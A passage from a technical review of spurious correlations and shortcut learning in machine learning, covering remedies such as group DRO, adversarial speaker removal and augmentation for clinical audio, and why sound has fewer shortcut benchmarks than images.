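*Gradient Starvation* also proposes a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores. This limits how far an easy cue can raise the margins, so the other examples keep some influence on training. The paper tests the method on pictures of digits whose colour matched the label in about 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network that received the images without colour. The method needs no labels for the cue, but the researchers used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty. Colour predicted the label better than shape did in training, so only the test data indicated that shape deserved more weight. The paper's other tests also use images.

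### Reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which rewards a model for using a cue that is usually right. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of the group on which the model does worst:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\right]$$

In the clinic example, the four groups would be patients with and without the hum, and volunteers with and without it. The hum-only model classifies every recording correctly in two groups and every recording incorrectly in the other two. The tremor-only model is right for 80% of each group, so it scores better under the new objective.

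In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), networks predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond, a trait linked to sex in the data. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 37.8% to 86.7%. That accuracy was still 78.9% when the researchers withheld the person's sex and supplied related attributes such as lipstick, so the method can work with only a rough indication of the cue. Group DRO somewhat lowers average accuracy, by about three points in a similar experiment in *Gradient Starvation*.

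Tests on speech have aimed to reduce differences in performance between groups, such as accents or languages. *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024) found the smallest differences between accents with group DRO, without a loss of average accuracy. *CTC-DRO* (2025) adapts the method to differences between languages, and *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) applies it to pretraining, with a penalty that keeps the group weights closer to equal. These results don't show that reweighting would stop a detector from using room noise. The direct evidence on spurious cues comes from images and written text, including sentence pairs in which words such as "no" predict a contradiction.

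Reweighting also requires recordings that don't fit the correlation. If 1,000 training recordings had the same proportions as the clinic's collection, only 25 patients would lack the hum, and a network could memorise them.

Last-layer retraining needs fewer cue labels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that ordinary training learns both the intended and the spurious features, and that the last layer merely weights them badly. Developers can therefore keep the rest of the network and retrain only the last layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) questions whether this is enough, and *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) extends the method to features from earlier layers.

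This argument is hard to reconcile with gradient starvation, in which the network may never learn the harder feature. If no layer of the melody network contained information about keys, retraining the last layer couldn't recover it. The argument is more plausible for a pretrained encoder, which learned its features before any training on the biased labels. The main evidence is again from images and text, but the EEG experiment by Mussabayeva and colleagues comes close to testing the argument on signals. Their classifiers used frozen encoders, and weighting the data to break the link with the reference electrode made the classifiers' decisions depend much less on it.

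### Removing a known factor

Adversarial removal tries to make the encoder discard the cue. A second classifier tries to predict the cue, such as the speaker's identity, from the encoder's vectors. Training improves this classifier as usual but reverses its effect on the encoder, which learns to make the prediction harder. For a model that detects illness, the encoder's objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{illness}} - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}$$

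where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the encoder has to hide the speaker.

On the melodies, the method made the network less affected by the link between timbre and key, and improved its performance on waveforms not in the training data. The method failed when the link was perfect or nearly perfect. This is hard to avoid, because hiding timbre also hides key when the two always coincide.

Results on real speech are less consistent. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial removal on the DAIC-WOZ depression interviews. Every model had 5,117 training segments and the same 714 test segments from 38 people. When the test speakers were "new", all training segments came from other people. To make the test speakers "familiar", the researchers replaced 714 training segments with other segments from those speakers. The table gives accuracy in per cent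 without and with adversarial removal.

| Model | Encoder | New speakers | Familiar speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | Frozen | 54.1 → 57.6 | 76.8 → 75.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | Fine-tuned | 58.7 → 62.4 | 97.7 → 94.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | Frozen | 64.5 → 55.9 | 76.3 → 79.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | Fine-tuned | 70.3 → 66.6 | 98.3 → 96.5 |
| XLS-R and acoustic measurements | Frozen | 57.3 → 59.4 | 62.3 → 67.1 |
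| XLS-R and acoustic measurements | Fine-tuned | 58.7 → 54.8 | 67.0 → 54.8 |

On new speakers, adversarial removal helped three models and harmed three, but the test included only 38 people, so the differences could be due to chance. The two identical scores of 54.8% in the last row match what a model would get by giving every segment the more common answer, so most of the results on new speakers are not far above guessing. The removal was also incomplete. In the wav2vec 2.0 models, a classifier could still identify the speaker in 67% to 94% of segments from familiar speakers, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

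Two earlier papers on depression detection are more favourable to speaker disentanglement. *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement* (2022) reports an improvement for every type of feature it tested. *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals* (2023) obtained better results by penalising some layers more than others.

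In *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (Yan, Simons and Urovi, 2026), removing speaker information raised the AUC for distinguishing between asthma and COPD flare-ups from 0.65 to 0.73, but the AUC for distinguishing flare-ups from stable periods stayed at 0.60. This makes sense because a person's identity can indicate which disease they have, but identity alone can't indicate a flare-up when each person supplied equal numbers of recordings from both states. However, each test had only five people, and the published intervals are about as narrow as one would expect if their recordings were treated as independent.

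The same study shows how removing speaker identity can also remove signs of illness. Yan and colleagues converted all the recordings to one person's voice before training. A simple classifier's AUC for distinguishing flare-ups from stable periods in new speakers fell from 0.62 to 0.44. The drop more likely came from destroyed or distorted signs of a flare-up than from the loss of identity cues, because identity was unrelated to the label in this task. Yan and colleagues, however, interpret the drop as evidence that the classifier had relied on identity.

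### What pretrained encoders retain

To find out what an encoder retains, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something such as the recording site from the encoder's vectors. The site test on UCLASS was one such probe. In the depression experiment, a probe of frozen wav2vec 2.0 picked the correct speaker out of 38 for 95.9% of segments. Each person had given only one interview, so the probe may have relied on the microphone and room as well as the voice. For XLS-R the figure was only 8%, but this may be because the probe failed to learn, not because the encoder had discarded information about the speaker.

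Retention alone doesn't make a classifier depend on a cue, as the heart recordings showed. Freezing the encoder doesn't prevent dependence either. The AudioSet classifiers of Bolaños and colleagues used a small network on top of a frozen encoder and still learned four of the five planted shortcuts. Abu Ayoub and colleagues found that large frozen encoders remained sensitive to changed backgrounds with most classification methods. In two smaller networks, they traced this sensitivity to the first block of layers, so a remedy that changes only the last layer has to work with features that already mix the sound and its background.

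Fine-tuning can increase a model's dependence on a spurious cue. In the depression experiment, including the test speakers in the training data raised accuracy by 23 points when the classifier used the last layer of a frozen wav2vec 2.0, and by 39 points after fine-tuning. The probe identified speakers slightly less often after fine-tuning, at 91%, so fine-tuning apparently taught the classifier to use speaker information that was already available. Similarly, in the synthetic speech detectors tested by Rubio and colleagues, padding with silence harmed the fine-tuned version more than the frozen one.

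In both cases, the cue helped predict the labels in the training data. Fine-tuning might reduce a model's dependence on the cue when the new data break that correlation, but the evidence for this is thin. The fine-tuned detector trained with trimming was less sensitive to silence, but there was no frozen detector trained with trimming for comparison. When background sounds changed, a small network that adapted all its layers to five labelled clips per class lost 4.2 points, and a similar method that adapted only the last layer lost 5.4. This difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Both wav2vec 2.0 models also did better on new speakers after fine-tuning than when frozen.

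### Small collections, used for years

With few speakers, an irrelevant property can separate the classes by luck. TORGO has seven speakers with dysarthria and eight without. If a measurement has nothing to do with dysarthria, the chance that every speaker in one group scores higher than every speaker in the other is 2 in 6,435. One of the feature sets that Jouaiti and Ma used has 6,373 measurements, so about two of them should separate the groups this way by chance. Testing on held-out speakers exposes a coincidence that holds only among the training speakers, but not one that holds for all fifteen. With the 37 speakers of MDVR-KCL, the expected number of such coincidences is practically zero.

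Reusing a dataset then discourages researchers from removing the cue. If other groups report 95% on the clinic's recordings, a group whose tremor-only model gets 80% will struggle to publish it, even though that model is the one that works elsewhere. Yeh and colleagues cite published accuracies of 93.9% and 96.5% on DAIC-WOZ, close to what their fine-tuned models achieved on speakers who were also in the training data. Such overlap could therefore produce the published scores, though the similarity doesn't prove that those studies had it.

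Reusing a benchmark seems to prolong the life of its cues, but this is inferred from history, as no experiment has compared a field that reuses one benchmark with a field that doesn't. Researchers used GTZAN for eleven years before Sturm catalogued its faults, and Rubio and colleagues trace a series of artefacts in the ASVspoof data from the 2017 edition onwards. The obvious remedy is to collect new data, but new collections often repeat the old procedure. Dataset makers could also publish the score of a cue-only test, such as a classifier trained on the silences, as a baseline for later results.

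### Trimming, denoising and augmentation

Developers can also change the recordings instead of the training objective. The table compares these methods with the others, and its last column shows what kind of data researchers have used to test each one against an accidental cue.

| Remedy | What one must know beforehand | What it may cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced collection or matching | Which sources or traits to balance | Participants who have no match | Melodies, coughs and speech |
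| Group reweighting | The cue in every training example | Accuracy on common groups | Images and text |
| Last-layer retraining | The cue in a small balanced set | Accuracy on common groups | Images and text, and a close equivalent on EEG |
| Spectral decoupling | How strong a penalty to use, which takes data without the link | Some average accuracy | Images |
| Adversarial removal | The cue in the training examples | Signs of illness that vary with the speaker | Melodies and clinical speech |
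| Trimming | That the cue is in the silence | Pauses and breaths | Synthetic speech |
| Denoising | That the cue is background noise | Quiet or breathy speech | Clinical speech |
| Augmentation | Which property to vary | Fine detail that noise or compression hides | Synthetic speech |

Trimming is the most specific of the three changes to recordings. It is reasonable for a synthetic speech detector but a bad choice for a dementia detector, which may need the pauses. Its benefit is hard to isolate because Rubio and colleagues tested it only in combination with other augmentations. The resulting detector was less sensitive to silence, but it performed worse than the standard one on the 2021 data, with a detection cost of 0.442 compared with 0.302.

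Testing only the silences in denoised recordings can miss a cue that remains in the speech. After noise reduction, the recording site was much harder to predict from the UCLASS silences, as was the diagnosis from the Pitt silences. But when Jouaiti and Ma trained on whole denoised UCLASS recordings, the F1 for the site was 0.85 with wav2vec 2.0, the same as before denoising, and it stayed about the same or rose with the other two feature sets. The software had apparently removed noise from the pauses but left the room's effect on the speech. The two sites may also have recorded different kinds of speakers, which noise reduction wouldn't change.

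Augmentation varies a property at random during training so that it no longer predicts the label. Augmenting only some of the recordings leaves part of the cue in place. Suppose the Parkinson's group mixes the clinic's hum into a random half of its recordings. The hum is then present in 97.5% of the patients' files and 52.5% of the volunteers', and the accuracy of the rule "hum means patient" falls from 95% to 72.5%, below that of the tremor. But a recording without the hum is still 19 times as likely to come from a volunteer as from a patient, so a model can use the hum's absence as a cue. Mixing the hum into every recording would remove that cue too, if the added hum drowned out the original, but the model would then have no training examples without the hum.

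## Whether and why sound has been studied less than images

Audio researchers often say that spurious correlations have been studied less in sound than in images. Jouaiti and Ma write that systematic audits of clinical speech datasets remain limited. Abu Ayoub and colleagues call spurious correlations largely unexplored in few-shot audio classification, where a model learns each class from a handful of clips. But researchers have a reason to call their own topic neglected, so a count of datasets is better evidence.

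### Counting the datasets

Two surveys list datasets that researchers use to study spurious correlations. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists 29. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 21, and its expanded version, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2026), lists 45. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a suite of ten datasets that many researchers use to test models under domain shift. The table counts each row of a published list as one dataset, and it counts video, X-rays and questions about pictures as images.

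| List | Total | Images | Text or code | Molecules and other graphs | Time series | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* | 29 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ye and colleagues, first version | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *The Clever Hans Mirage* | 45 | 33 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Koh and colleagues | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of the lists has a sound dataset. Ye and colleagues added graph datasets and more text datasets in the second version of their survey, but none for sound. Of the seven earlier surveys that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* compares, none focuses on sound; three cover images, two cover language and two are general.

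The count is crude, however. At least six of the ten WILDS datasets are also in *The Clever Hans Mirage*. Six of the 26 image datasets in the first row are altered versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which are collections of tiny pictures of digits and clothes, so the count overstates how much separate work there is on images. The zero for sound is slightly too low, because *Synthia's Melody*, with its planted link between timbre and key, appeared in 2023 and would have fitted both surveys.

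A larger omission is that the lists in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cover datasets for controlled experiments, where the cue is known, and leave out ordinary datasets in which someone later found one. This excludes GTZAN, the 2019 ASVspoof data and the Pitt corpus, which account for much of what researchers know about cues in sound. Even where the survey discusses ordinary datasets of this kind separately, all its examples are images or text.

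The count also has no baseline, because none of the surveys estimates what share of machine-learning datasets are sound datasets. If the share were one in twenty and the surveys had picked at random, a list of 29 would contain no sound datasets 23% of the time, and a list of 45 about 10% of the time. If the share were one in ten, these chances would be 5% and 1%. The lists are therefore good evidence that sound gets less attention than images in total, but they don't show whether it gets less than expected for the size of the field.

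Sound benchmarks have appeared since, including SpurAudio and the AudioSet pairs of applause with laughter and birds with wind, but image research has advanced too. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 124 types of spurious correlation from real datasets and wrote eleven multiple-choice questions about each, for models that take images and text. The best of the 15 models they tested got 35.0% right. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, which they take as a sign that training on many kinds of cue helps with unfamiliar ones. This experiment would be hard to repeat with SpurAudio, because it has only one kind of cue, a background sound mixed in on purpose.

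Text also lags behind images, as Maheronnaghsh and Alvanagh say in *Robustness to Spurious Correlation* that even text needs more attention compared with vision. The amount of work on images may therefore need explaining more than the lack of work on sound.

### Looking and listening

At least six explanations for the gap are plausible. Researchers have checked whether the facts behind some of them are true, but nobody has tested whether any of them caused the gap.

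One possible reason is that a person can look over a page of thumbnails in a minute but has to play a recording to hear it. SpurAudio's annotators rated 50,116 five-second mixtures, which take almost 70 hours to play once. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* suggests that images also appeal to researchers because people are good at many visual tasks, such as ignoring irrelevant marks added to pictures to mislead a model.

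But GTZAN takes little more than eight hours to play, and Sturm found hardly any sign that the researchers who used it had listened to it. A day of listening is little compared with the work of publishing a paper, so it seems more likely that few people saw a reason to listen.

Looking at pictures isn't a reliable check either. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people who had not heard about spurious cues did not clearly reject the faulty models. Ye and colleagues describe networks that could identify the hospital a chest X-ray came from, and others that could identify the institution that had submitted a tissue sample to a large cancer archive, even after the usual corrections for differences between sites. People probably wouldn't notice such differences at a glance. Jouaiti and Ma mention a study of COVID-19 detection in which covering the lungs in the X-rays made no difference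 to some models. Like training a speech model on silence, this test doesn't depend on anyone seeing the cue.

A second explanation is that people can't hear some cues. Listeners are unlikely to notice good MP3 compression, for example, but a detector of synthetic speech can come to depend on it. Inaudibility may explain why some cues remain undiscovered, but images can have imperceptible cues too. It also doesn't explain how an easily heard cue, the length of the opening silence, got into and undermined ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark.

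### Tools and labels

Image researchers often look for cues by highlighting the pixels that most influenced a model. A highlighted patch of grass is easy to recognise, but a highlighted patch of a spectrogram could be a vowel, a cough or an echo. This third explanation is plausible, but none of the studies described here compares how well people interpret highlighted images and highlighted spectrograms.

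Bolaños and colleagues (2026) document a different shortage, that of tools for auditing a whole audio dataset. Such tools exist for images. SpRAy groups the explanations for many pictures to find strategies that a model uses repeatedly for a class. DOMINO finds groups of pictures on which a model makes systematic errors and describes those groups in words. Most explanation methods for audio deal with one clip at a time. Researchers have adapted a few methods that look for class-wide concepts to music and voice disorders, but these need access to the model's internals or a special design. As far as Bolaños and colleagues know, their method is the first for audio that needs neither.

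That method also weakens the argument about spectrograms, because it describes the influential segments in words, so its users never have to read a spectrogram. How well it works depends on the audio-language models that generate the descriptions. Two of the six models contributed to 20 of the 22 concepts that passed the agreement rule, and two others contributed to only nine.

Researchers found most of the known cues in sound without any explanation method. Chettri and colleagues compared the beginnings and ends of files, Liu and colleagues trained a model on silence, and Sturm identified the songs that the excerpts came from. More readable heat maps would have made little difference.

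The fourth explanation is that sound datasets seldom include labels for the background, the recording device or the room. Most remedies need this information for at least some recordings. Abu Ayoub and colleagues write that existing audio benchmarks offer little control over the background. A few examples suggest that researchers study the correlations they have labels for. AudioSet has labels for when each sound occurs, so Bolaños and colleagues could select applause with and without laughter. PTB-XL has labels for the recording device, so researchers could test whether ECG models depend on it.

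WILDS offers some direct evidence, because Koh and colleagues explain why they did not include speech. They knew that commercial speech recognisers made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, but the companies' training data was not public. They name five public speech collections with information about the speakers, but some lacked a wide enough range of backgrounds and accents, and others consisted of people reading aloud, which differs from natural speech. The obstacle was a lack of suitable recordings. However, the labels they wanted described speakers, and a collection can have those labels without having any for rooms or microphones.

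Nobody seems to have counted how often sound datasets label spurious cues, compared with image datasets. Image datasets rarely label them either, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes adding such labels as very expensive. Waterbirds, a popular image benchmark, avoids the problem by placing birds on chosen backgrounds. This should be even easier with sound, because recordings can be mixed without cutting anything out first, so missing labels can't explain why SpurAudio appeared about seven years after Waterbirds.

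### Small collections and a small field

A fifth explanation is that clinical recordings are scarce. The five chest X-ray collections that Ye and colleagues list have between 21,165 and 377,110 images each, whereas the Pitt experiments used recordings from 267 people and TORGO has fifteen speakers. Koh and colleagues add that strict privacy laws often prevent hospitals from sharing data, which is one reason few benchmarks of patient records are widely used.

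The datasets' small sizes are well documented, but privacy law applies to X-rays too, and WILDS includes tissue slides from five hospitals. Perhaps hospitals are more reluctant to share speech because a stranger can identify a patient more easily from a voice than from an X-ray without a name on it. Researchers have still audited small datasets, since training a model on the silences requires no new recordings, but the results are imprecise, as they were with TORGO's three-speaker test set. A shortage of patients also can't explain why music and everyday sounds are missing from the lists.

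The last explanation is that fewer people work on sound. It is the simplest explanation and could account for the whole gap if sound makes up a twentieth of machine learning, but it has the least evidence. If it were right, we would also expect fewer sound datasets of every kind, not a particular shortage of datasets with known cues. Testing it would require finding what share of papers on each kind of data check for accidental cues.

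### Older names for the same problem

These explanations assume that the research is missing, but some of it may exist under other names. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists several terms under which researchers have worked on the problem, including simplicity bias and distributionally robust optimisation. Ye and colleagues add dataset bias and group robustness. Speech and music researchers used to describe the problem in other terms.

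In speech research, the "channel" is everything a voice passes through on its way to the file, such as a microphone and a telephone line. Suppose a bank has one recording of each customer's voice, and one customer made hers with a cheap headset. Software that verifies callers may learn the sound of the headset along with her voice. It could then accept an impostor who uses the same headset and reject the customer when she calls from another phone. The headset predicts her identity in the bank's data, just as the hum predicts the diagnosis in the clinic's data.

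Methods for removing this cue, called channel compensation, are decades old. A fixed channel multiplies the strength of each frequency $k$ by a constant $H(k)$. If $S_f(k)$ is the speech in frame $f$ and $X_f(k)$ is the recording, then

$$\log X_f(k) = \log H(k) + \log S_f(k)$$

The channel's contribution is the same in every frame, so subtracting the average over all frames removes it:

$$\log X_f(k) - \overline{\log X(k)} = \log S_f(k) - \overline{\log S(k)}$$

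This requires no microphone labels. But it also removes the average spectrum of the voice, which helps distinguish speakers. It doesn't remove a hum, because a hum adds to the speech instead of multiplying it.

Later methods tried to remove everything that changes from one recording of a person to the next, which speech researchers call session variability. Joint factor analysis summarises each recording as a long vector of numbers, $M$, and splits it into parts:

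$$M = m + Vy + Dz + Ux$$

Here $m$ is the average over all speakers, $Vy$ and $Dz$ describe this speaker, and $Ux$ describes the session. Researchers estimate $U$ from several recordings of each person, since differences between recordings of the same person can't be part of that person's identity. The software then leaves out $Ux$ when it compares two voices.

This research addressed the same problem as work on shortcuts, and solved it fairly well for speaker identity. The solution is harder to apply to diagnosis. In the Parkinson's example, no speaker was recorded in both rooms, so the method would treat the difference between the rooms as a difference between speakers. Many clinical collections also have only one session per person.

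In 2006 and 2007, music researchers working on the album effect and artist filters were already examining whether a classifier had learned a band's sound instead of its genre. Sturm proposed his test for "horses" in 2014, six years before *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

Much of the other older research shouldn't be counted as early work on spurious correlations, because it was only about domain shift. One example is getting a speech recogniser trained on studio recordings to work over the telephone. The telephone line doesn't make any particular word more likely, so the recogniser can't learn to use it as a cue. Abu Ayoub and colleagues write that studies of robustness in audio mostly concern shifts like this, between datasets, recording conditions or acoustic scenes.

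Counting older work that studied the same question under other names would narrow the gap between sound and images, though nobody has searched with both vocabularies to measure by how much. Image research also has older work, such as a 2010 study of object recognition that Koh and colleagues cite for distribution shifts, so a search for "shortcut learning" undercounts both fields. The change in vocabulary may also exaggerate the recent growth in research on sound. Liu and colleagues, Jouaiti and Ma, and Bolaños and colleagues all use "Clever Hans" or "shortcut" in their titles, so a search for those terms finds their papers but misses a 2007 paper on artist filters. Sound researchers noticed the problem early, but they have built fewer shared benchmarks with known cues than image researchers have.

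### Molecules and network traffic

If the explanations above are right, they should also apply to other data that most people can't judge by looking. The surveys and WILDS together contain three datasets of molecules and none of network traffic.

The availability of group labels explains this difference better than ease of checking does. Even a chemist can't see decoy bias in a single molecule, because it is a pattern across thousands of them. But Koh and colleagues group their molecules by scaffold, the core of the structure, which software can work out from the structure itself, so all 437,929 molecules in the dataset have a group label without anyone having to annotate them. There is no similar rule for working out which room or microphone was used for a recording.

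However, this explanation does not account for network traffic. Its headers hold addresses and counters in named fields, so many cues there also come already labelled, yet the lists include no traffic datasets. Privacy may matter more here, since recorded traffic can reveal what people do online. The number of researchers may also matter, but nobody has counted them for either traffic or sound.

The three molecule datasets are also poor evidence of how much chemists have studied shortcuts, because testing a model on new scaffolds mainly tests how it handles domain shift. DUD-E, the dataset on which networks did equally well without the protein, is on none of the lists, probably because, like GTZAN, it was an ordinary benchmark before anyone found the cue. Chen and colleagues called its flaws "decoy bias" and "analogue bias", and a search for "shortcut learning" could easily miss papers that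 use those terms too.
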